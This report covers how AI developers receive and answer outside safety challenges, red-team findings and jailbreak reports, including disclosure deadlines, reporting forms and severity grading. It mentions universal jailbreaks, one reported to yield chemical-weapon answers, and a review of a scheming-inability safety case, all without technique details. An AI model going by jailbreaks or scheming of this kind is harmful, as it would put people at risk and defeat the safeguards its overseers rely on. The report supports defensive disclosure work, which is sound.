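# How AI Developers Should Respond to Outside Safety Challenges and Red-Team Findings

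## What outside safety challenges are and who makes them

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour, and so do outside nonprofit evaluators, academics, security researchers and government institutes. Sometimes one of these outsiders tells a company that its model is unsafe, or that it had no good grounds for calling the model safe. This report covers what the company must say in response and what follows if it says nothing.

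Software security, financial auditing and the courts have long-standing rules for handling outside challenges, but AI developers mostly improvise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most outside testers had only the access that any customer has. The few with more worked under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public. Some arrangements have since become much closer. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

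### Basic terms

A *finding* is one documented result of a test or review. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models that drew partly on an internal survey of model use. METR (2026) reviewed the report and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as negative. This finding is small and specific, and anyone with the survey data could check it quickly.

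A *safety challenge* is a specific, reasoned claim by an outsider that a system is unsafe or that a developer's safety claim lacks support. METR made one when it cited the miscount along with several larger problems and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Someone who posts only that a chatbot seems dangerous has not made a safety challenge, because the developer has no specific claim or reasoning to answer.

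*Red-teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots this way. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, reserves the word for tests before deployment, but most people would also use it for the GAO's tests of chatbots already on the market.

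*Evaluation* is a broader term for any measurement of a model's properties, adversarial or not. For example, the index launched with Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with the company's own adversarial test, so part of this evaluation is red-teaming.

In a *methodology review*, an outsider assesses whether a developer's tests measure what the developer thinks they measure, without running any tests. This definition comes from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum also acknowledges that a reviewer who only reads a test's design cannot catch errors that appear when someone runs it. Before OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, METR did a methodology review for the company and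 made 17 recommendations.

An *audit* is a structured check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, usually with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues think that auditing in their full sense of the term does not yet exist for frontier AI. But they count METR's 2025 review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the auditor largely accepts what the company says as true. They very roughly estimate that an audit at that level costs $300,000 to $600,000.

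### A broken safeguard and a weak argument

When someone reports that a safeguard fails, a test can settle whether they are right. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of a system. To reproduce and repair a flaw, the developer needs to know the model, the version, the product through which the tester reached it, and how to trigger the failure. Reproducing a failure is a little harder with language models, because the same request can get a good response nine times and a bad one the tenth. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore want reporters to state how often the bad output appears.

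Some outside challenges dispute a developer's argument, which can't be fixed with a software patch. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development was very low. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion. But it accepted the conclusion because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, supported it.

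METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought Anthropic had not shown it to be true. Replying that the model is safe does not answer such a challenge, because the reviewer has not claimed otherwise. More evidence, better reasoning, a weaker claim, or a demonstration that the reviewer misread the argument would help. Anthropic chose to revise its report, and METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

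The two types of complaint can overlap. Anthropic could correct the miscounted response in one line, but METR's objection to the size of the survey would still stand. And if a developer rates a risk as low because its safeguards work, then once enough testers have broken those safeguards, its argument is also flawed.

### Four relationships between tester and developer

How much a challenger can see, and how hard the challenger is to ignore, depends on the challenger's relationship with the developer. (Usage differs here. Longpre and Appel reserve "third party" for researchers with no contract, while Brundage and colleagues apply it to contractors as well. The wider sense is more useful when the subject is everyone outside the company.)

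Contracted evaluators see more than other outside challengers, but they are often the least free to discuss it. For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI showed METR a draft paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of tests. In return, METR had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. According to CNA, Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and don't need permission, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR, so far the only evaluator in the top tier, also has employee-like access. It may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

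Evaluators' funding varies as much as their access. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but it accepts access and free model usage from developers, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains. Some other evaluators depend on developers for funding. An evaluator's leverage over a developer comes from its reputation, because a company that invites a reviewer wants to be able to cite the review, and the reviewer can decline to endorse the company's claim. But the developer chooses its reviewers, so a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid refusing.

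A bounty participant looks for flaws in return for a reward, usually in the version of the product that customers use. The developer pays the reward and decides which reports qualify. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels, including the bounty programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These three programmes accept only vulnerabilities in the company's own systems, and Google accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack it distinguishes. All three allow some form of public disclosure. Participants have little leverage, because a developer that rules a report out of scope owes them nothing under the programme, and they can only take the finding elsewhere.

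Uninvited researchers work through ordinary accounts, at their own or an employer's expense, and publish what they like when they like. Because they don't need the developer's approval, they have more leverage over it than their access would suggest. They are legally vulnerable, however, because many terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and either phrase, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety testing. Longpre and Appel ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise to take no legal action against good-faith researchers who follow published rules. Without that protection and a clear place to send reports, many researchers find flaws and tell nobody.

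Government testers are publicly funded. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release by agreement with the developer, occasionally with access to internal documents or to the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Brundage and colleagues credit these tests with exposing problems that developers then addressed before release. The GAO ran its covert test without anyone's agreement. What an agency may publish depends on its mandate and on any confidentiality it accepted in exchange for access. Agencies have leverage over developers because the state can legislate or stop buying, though developers have mostly taken part in pre-release tests voluntarily. Nine countries and the European Union now coordinate such work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which issued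 guidance for third-party evaluators in July.

Unlike outside challengers, employees who object can be fired. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. The three said the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff had until then drawn freely on independent safety organisations. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and repeated a commitment to embed external assessors, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

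### The burden behind a published safety claim

In a risk report, a developer argues, with evidence, how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered four threats and rated two of them more severe than before, though neither above "low". Outsiders have also begun to write such assessments. METR based its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

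A developer that publishes a claim of low risk takes on some burden of supporting it, mainly because it holds nearly all the evidence. It has the test logs, the unreleased models and the staff who ran the tests, while readers have only what it published. If readers had to disprove the claim, the developer could win most arguments by disclosing little. The developer also bears this burden because it acts on the claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) and places responsibility on the organisation that relies on it to release the model. On this view, the developer should give reviewers enough detail to judge whether its tests are valid and relevant.

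A developer has to support only the claim it made, as strongly as it made it, so a claim that risk is "very low" requires stronger support than a claim that it is "low". It need not refute every critic, since a challenger must first point to a particular gap. It also need not show the public everything if a credible outsider can review the material instead. During the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic for more non-public evidence and got it, and both sides revised their documents several times. METR judged the redactions in the public version justified on balance.

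However, confidentiality is a weaker excuse for withholding test details than it may appear. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published about chemical and biological tests of three models. Each company included useful details that the other two left out, so each omitted detail was one that a competitor had considered fit to publish.

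One reasonable worry is that outside challenges punish candour. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic revealed a lot of new information in August that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. If critics only challenge what developers publish, the easiest way to avoid criticism is to publish nothing. But a safety claim that nobody may challenge is worth little to the people relying on it, and a company that releases a model implies that the model is safe enough to release, even if it publishes nothing. Rather than go easier on candid companies, it seems better for critics to press the silent ones harder.

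### Five duties

Critics who say a company "did not respond" may be referring to any of five duties. The gpt-oss review helps distinguish these duties because METR recorded what OpenAI did at each point.

| Duty | What it asks of the developer | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| To acknowledge | Confirm that the report has reached someone who can act on it | Received the 17 recommendations through its researchers and its Safety Advisory Group |
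| To answer with reasons | Accept or reject each point and explain why | Told METR which recommendations it had adopted and gave rationales for the others |
| To fix | Change the system, the test or the claim | Adopted 9 of the 17, by its own count |
| To publish | Put the finding and the reply where outsiders can read them | Listed in the model card which recommendations it had applied, and why |
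| To permit publication | Let the challenger give its own account | Approved METR's post after asking it to remove a reference to a confidential draft |

OpenAI did not carry out nearly half of the recommendations, but it responded to those too. One of its answers is more doubtful. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as highly capable in a dangerous field. OpenAI first described a "holistic process", then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. METR marked the point as partially addressed, which is probably why its own tally of adopted recommendations is eight.

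In November 2026, Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day. In the text reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Whether Anthropic's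 response was adequate depends on whether one thinks it had a duty to disclose the evidence, or only to permit publication and give reasons for the redactions.

### From receipt to public judgement

A full exchange has seven steps. Uninvited researchers sometimes skip to the sixth, and the middle steps can repeat when the two sides dispute an argument. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the February 11, 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, then reviewed a revision that METR received on March 3.

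1. The challenger sends the report, often before publishing anything (security researchers call this coordinated disclosure), and the developer acknowledges it.
2. The developer works out what it has in hand. It tries to reproduce a flaw, or sets a disputed argument against the evidence it holds.
3. The developer decides whether it must answer, and how fully.
4. It replies with reasons and, where the challenger is right, repairs the system or revises the claim.
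5. The challenger shows the developer a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a controlled chance to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, with their objections on the record where appropriate.
6. The two sides settle any redactions, and the challenger publishes.
7. Customers, regulators and other researchers judge the reply, or its absence. If a company has refused access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company's claim.

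## Reporting a flaw and getting it acknowledged

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher gives the company time to repair a flaw before publishing it. Security researchers and software companies have argued for decades over how much time to allow, and most proposals for AI borrow from the rules they settled on. During the wait, someone also has to judge how severe the flaw is and warn anyone else affected.

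### How software security got its deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between for researchers and software companies since 1988, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish each flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the company had a fix.

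That is still the default under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an industry standard. It tells the company its plans in advance and posts the company's statement even when the company disputes CERT/CC's assessment. CERT/CC publishes unfixed flaws because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often release what they know anyway, to force the company to act. If a company never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert firms that build on the product, sends the company a reminder and publishes.

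Two international standards cover the company's side. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) sets out how a company should receive reports and disclose flaws to users. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) divides the work in between into phases: preparation, receipt, verification, developing a remedy, release and follow-up.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted deadlines after its researchers had let companies choose the publication date for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company ships a fix in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. If the company commits to shipping a fix within 14 days after the deadline, the team may wait for it.

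By July 2025, Project Zero had handled 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a fix. Google had granted longer extensions in ten cases. Project Zero admits that some companies put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of this success may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported.

In July 2025 the team changed its policy again when Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero publicly lists each report within about a week of sending it. The entry gives the company, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis wanted to help firms that build on other firms' code, because they often learn about a fix long after it is made. Google Project Zero was still updating the list in November 2026.

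AI companies now send reports of flaws as well as receive them. Anthropic uses Claude to find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the company's 90-day disclosure deadline with much shorter ones from January 2027.

| Who reports the flaw | Usual time before publication | If attackers already use the flaw | Wait for full details after a fix |
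|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | Shorter, case by case | No set period |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus up to 14 if a fix is close | 7 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, plus 14 on request | 7 days, plus 7 on request | Usually 30 days |

CERT/CC doubts that a deadline shorter than 45 days would help, since large organisations already struggle to meet that one. Anthropic wrote its policy to account for AI tools that find flaws faster and more cheaply, which also increase the number of reports. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, participants described growing workloads at every stage from triage to repair.

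### Finding somewhere to send it

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed extending these procedures to AI flaws that are not security holes. People were then reporting such flaws ad hoc. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the 34-author paper that Longpre and Appel summarise, proposed a fuller plan, with a standard form for reports, a disclosure programme at every developer and a central hub to pass reports on.

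Each programme would let people report flaws, anonymously if they wished, and stay in touch with the developer while it reproduced and fixed the flaws. The developer would publish rules for testers, including a safe harbour for those who follow them, and would accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Longpre and Appel complain that many companies offer only an email address. Shayne Longpre, one of the paper's lead authors, says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that the reporter usually either emails the developer and the flaw is never heard of again, or shames the developer on social media.

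The gaps are widest for *jailbreaks*, which are ways to get a model to do things its safeguards should block. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reviewed the large developers one by one in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both have found universal jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers. They therefore know the reporting channels well but are not neutral about them.

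They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address.

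In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a Google reward programme for AI vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google thinks a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with what a model writes and asks people to report those through the product itself. Google has also argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

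Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's in-product tools. When they used the thumbs-down button and its label for unsafe content, they got no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report. Google also has a legal complaint form, but warns on it that it may take no action. They could use either tool to report a particular bad answer, but not to describe a technique.

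Google may well be right that some jailbreaks take a long time to fix. That would justify a longer deadline, and perhaps no reward, but it's a poor reason not to acknowledge a report. Anthropic already runs an unpaid programme for reporting jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cybersecurity abilities in its model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

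Anthropic set this programme up after the US government cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, days after the model's launch in June 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that Anthropic is much more open about cyber than about weapons because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. They may be right about the timing, but there is also a reasonable case for treating the two differently. Defenders can use the details of a cyber flaw to patch their systems, while few people outside the developer could do anything useful with the details of a biological one.

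### What the report must contain

The standard form in the 2025 paper asks for the system involved, the time of the test, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, and the policies it violates. It also has tags to help the developer decide what to fix first. For bad outputs, Longpre and Appel would add the failure rate, so that a developer doesn't dismiss the report after getting one harmless answer.

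Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and counted 7 fields on OpenAI's security bounty form and 53 on the form of MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Longer forms give recipients more information but discourage reporters. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Most record the model's name but have no separate field for its version or for how the reporter accessed it. Recipients also wanted to know whether a flaw was already public, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

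To deal with this, the same group built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that it released in July 2026 after consulting 49 experts. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The first three questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If reporters answer yes to the last question, the form sends them to the proper authorities instead, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime.

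FLARE-AI accepts a much wider range of reports than the developers' own channels do, but it is a form for reporting flaws in systems. It would be awkward for an objection like METR's, that Anthropic's survey was too small to support its conclusion. That problem can't be reproduced by following a set of steps on a particular model version, and the developer would need to pass the report to whoever wrote the argument rather than to the engineers who maintain the safeguards.

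### Getting an answer

In software, companies and coordinators commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours, according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*. An acknowledgement commits the company to very little, but reporters need one before they can decide whether to wait, contact someone else or publish.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for reporting problems with its models. The email included screenshots of severely harmful answers, some about a chemical weapon, with the dangerous parts blacked out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only reply was automated. They suspect that fear of liability discourages developers from acknowledging such reports. An automated reply confirms that the email was delivered, but the reporter can't tell from it whether anyone has read the report or looked at the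 flaw.

A proper reporting programme doesn't guarantee a prompt answer either. Independent security researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their findings, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next. The findings were ordinary security flaws, which bounty programmes exist to handle.

In July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, responded by criticising the researchers, writing in a shared chat that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

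In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report sat in the official bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded well. The company then fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low.

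OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes any security report seriously and had acted immediately on the flaws that independent researchers raised. Both accounts could be true of the Objective-See case if OpenAI measures its response time from when the report reached the right engineers. That measure is generous to OpenAI, because getting the report to those engineers was the company's job. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also had to rely on personal contacts to draw attention to their findings, and most researchers don't have such contacts at OpenAI.

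CERT/CC advises publishing an expected acknowledgement time. A developer could also name a person to contact if that time passes without a reply, which would have spared Wardle some trouble. When Anthropic reports a flaw to others and hears nothing for 15 days, it aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator. Anthropic would have little reason to object if researchers held it to the same limit.

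### Deciding how severe it is

The severity grade largely determines how quickly a developer acts and how much it pays. Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with software makers about severity. When a company declines to fix a flaw, the team publishes the technical details and its own assessment of the company's response. It has found that this makes companies review its reports more carefully.

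AI developers and outsiders disagree more often. Gleave's organisation has good contacts at the large developers, yet he and Barton-Cooper report that developers dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act on any given finding. Developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves, often against unpublished criteria. They also have a reason to give low severity grades, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

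Anthropic is developing a scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has published a draft. It wants developers and governments to describe a jailbreak's risk in the same terms. Anthropic scores four things: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort a real attack would still take, and how easily attackers could get hold of the technique. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic may then raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

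Much still depends on judgement, especially about what attackers could already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as serious. If a jailbroken model found it today, the level would be 0, because every scanner detects it. This is sensible, but it lets a developer lower a grade by taking a generous view of what other tools can do. The rule against lowering the final level doesn't prevent this, because the developer makes that judgement earlier, when scoring the first item.

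*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November 2026. The system resembles the standard one for scoring software vulnerabilities and grades jailbreaks on similar grounds to Anthropic's. If competing developers use the same scale, an outsider can see when two of them grade similar jailbreaks differently, though a shared scale doesn't determine who does the grading.

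Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that, for now, developers publish grading criteria detailed enough for an expert to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a report's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each overruling in published statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports and grade them itself, using criteria drawn up with all the large developers.

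Longpre and Appel's hub would pass reports on without needing to grade them. It would add tags to help recipients set priorities and leave each developer to reach its own conclusions. CERT/CC doesn't rule on disagreements either, but it publishes the company's view alongside its own, and readers can compare them.

Publishing both views is the easiest option, and a developer could start immediately. It works well for software flaws, which many readers can assess for themselves, but badly for a biological jailbreak, because the evidence is too dangerous to publish. An independent expert would add the most in that case. A clearinghouse would go further, since the developer would no longer give the first grade, but it would take years to build, and under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan the developers would pay for its bounties. The appeal looks like the better place to begin, provided that the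 developer doesn't choose the expert.

### Warning other developers

A flaw in one model often turns up in others, because developers build models in similar ways. At present, the person who found the flaw usually has to tell every affected company. Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to each one. Separate reports take long enough that many people would understandably stop after one. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

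The developers could warn each other instead. Anthropic called for this in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, and the Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can't tell how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish figures. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass the reports they receive to competitors.

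The 2025 paper proposes a hub called a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone who might need to act, from training data suppliers to the makers of apps built on the model, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the length of the embargo and help settle requests to extend it.

FLARE-AI lets a reporter fill in one form and choose who should receive it. It suggests developers, government agencies and incident databases based on the reporter's answers. One destination is CERT/CC's case-handling system. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists there review each report and, if the report merits it, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also add the flaw to the public vulnerability catalogue. If CERT/CC takes on an AI case, its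 default 45-day disclosure deadline would presumably apply, and the developer would no longer control the timetable.

When FLARE-AI was released, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its makers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Wider sharing also has risks. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen embargoed sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a hub storing unfixed jailbreaks for every major model would be a tempting target for attackers. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, but each recipient still has a copy to protect.

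### Repairing the flaw and publishing it

Some of this is easier for AI developers than for software companies. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change its safeguards for everyone at once, so Project Zero's extra 30 days for users to install updates would serve little purpose. The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't repair copies that other people already have.

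It is harder to tell when the repair is finished. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, so blocking one may leave many others. Repairs also affect ordinary users. For Fable 5, Anthropic uses separate AI systems to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and deliberately sets them to block some harmless ones too, with a larger safety margin than for earlier models. A developer can nearly always catch more harmful requests by refusing more legitimate ones, so when it calls a flaw fixed, it is partly deciding how much refusal its customers will put up with.

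After trying to fix a reported flaw, a developer should say what it changed and how often the failure still occurs, and let the reporter test again. Project Zero's researchers already check companies' patches and have several times found that the first attempt was incomplete or created a new flaw.

The argument for publishing a flaw on a fixed date, whether or not it has been repaired, is also weaker for jailbreaks. Project Zero defends the practice on the grounds that its reports typically reveal only one part of an attack, and that anyone able to supply the rest could probably have built the attack without the report. A jailbreak may need no further work, so publishing one in full after 90 days could give it to people who would never have found it.

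But a deadline can apply to a partial disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the exact prompts and harmful answers confidential while letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. Project Zero's public list goes further in one respect by naming the company and the product within a week. A similar entry for Barton-Cooper's report to xAI would have let anyone see how long the report had been waiting, without giving attackers anything they could use.

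## Deciding when a developer must answer

Nothing obliged xAI to send Barton-Cooper more than an automated reply. OpenAI addressed each of METR's 17 recommendations, but it had invited the review and could have simply thanked METR. A duty to respond would require developers to give some reports more than an acknowledgment. A developer could meet that duty by explaining why it thinks a report is wrong.

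### The case for a duty

Developers should have to answer partly because they hold nearly all the evidence, which is also why they should have to support their safety claims. A researcher can show that a safeguard failed, but only the developer can search its logs for the same failure elsewhere or check whether another safeguard would have caught the output.

Most of the people at risk are not the company's customers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Many victims of such an incident would never have used the model. A company has some reason to answer its customers because they can leave, but bystanders have no such leverage.

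When replies are voluntary, developers also tend to answer the easier criticisms. Suppose outsiders raise 20 serious challenges in a year and the developer has a good answer to half of them. If it answers only those ten, readers see only the challenges it could answer well. A developer can be just as selective within one reply. A company less forthcoming than Anthropic could have corrected its miscounted survey response and ignored METR's complaint about the survey's size.

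Silence may also discourage reporting. Researchers who expect an answer have more reason to take the legal risk, although a duty to respond would not give them a safe harbour.

### The case against

The obvious objection to requiring answers is the number of reports, since anyone can now ask a chatbot for a plausible flaw report and send it within a minute. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were AI-generated junk, and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people, perhaps for half an hour and sometimes for much longer. In January 2026 curl announced that it would stop paying for reports.

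This objection would probably be fatal to a duty to give every email a considered reply, but it has much less force against a duty to answer only reports with enough evidence to check. Whether a person or an AI wrote a report is a poor test of whether it has that evidence. Anthropic expects answers when it reports flaws that Claude found, so it can hardly ignore someone else's report just because an AI helped write it.

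Replies can also help attackers who pose as researchers, for example by revealing which safeguard stopped an attack. This is a good reason for developers to keep most replies private and to tell strangers less than they tell known researchers. It doesn't justify silence, because someone who has already made a safeguard fail learns little from hearing that the developer reproduced the failure and expects to fix it next month.

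Company lawyers worry that a plaintiff could use a frank answer as an admission. Incident reports raise the same worry. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A duty to respond would need similar wording.

The hardest objection to meet seems to be that compulsory replies would turn into public relations. A company that must answer can give the job to its communications staff, then tell journalists that it has "responded to all concerns". Lawmakers can reduce this risk by specifying what a reply must contain, and someone can grade the replies, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does with answers to its safety recommendations. Neither measure would force a company to be candid, but critics can do more with an evasive answer to a precise question than with no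 answer, because they can quote it.

### What current rules require

Five sets of rules or commitments apply most directly to the large developers, and none requires a company to answer the person who reported a problem. They do require testing, monitoring, and reports to government or an auditor, and some could still make an outside finding hard to ignore.

**The EU code of practice.** Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains they may also show compliance in other ways. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

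The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and requires the developer to keep monitoring them after release. It gives anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as examples of how to do this. The developer must consider these examples but need not adopt any particular one. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment. If those evaluators follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing. It normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding.

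Before releasing a model, the developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate it, with a similar exemption for models that are no riskier. If the developer searches and finds nobody suitable, it can release the model anyway, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The closest thing to a duty to respond is the code's rule on updating the Model Report, in which a developer justifies its risks to the EU's AI Office. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. A new finding that a key test was invalid could qualify. The update must include a log of what changed and why, and the developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

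A strong outside challenge can force a developer to reconsider its argument and write down its reasons. But the developer decides whether the challenge is strong enough, and the code allows it "a reasonable amount of time". The reasons go to the AI Office, and the challenger may see no more than a public summary, which the developer must publish only if assessing or reducing the risk requires it.

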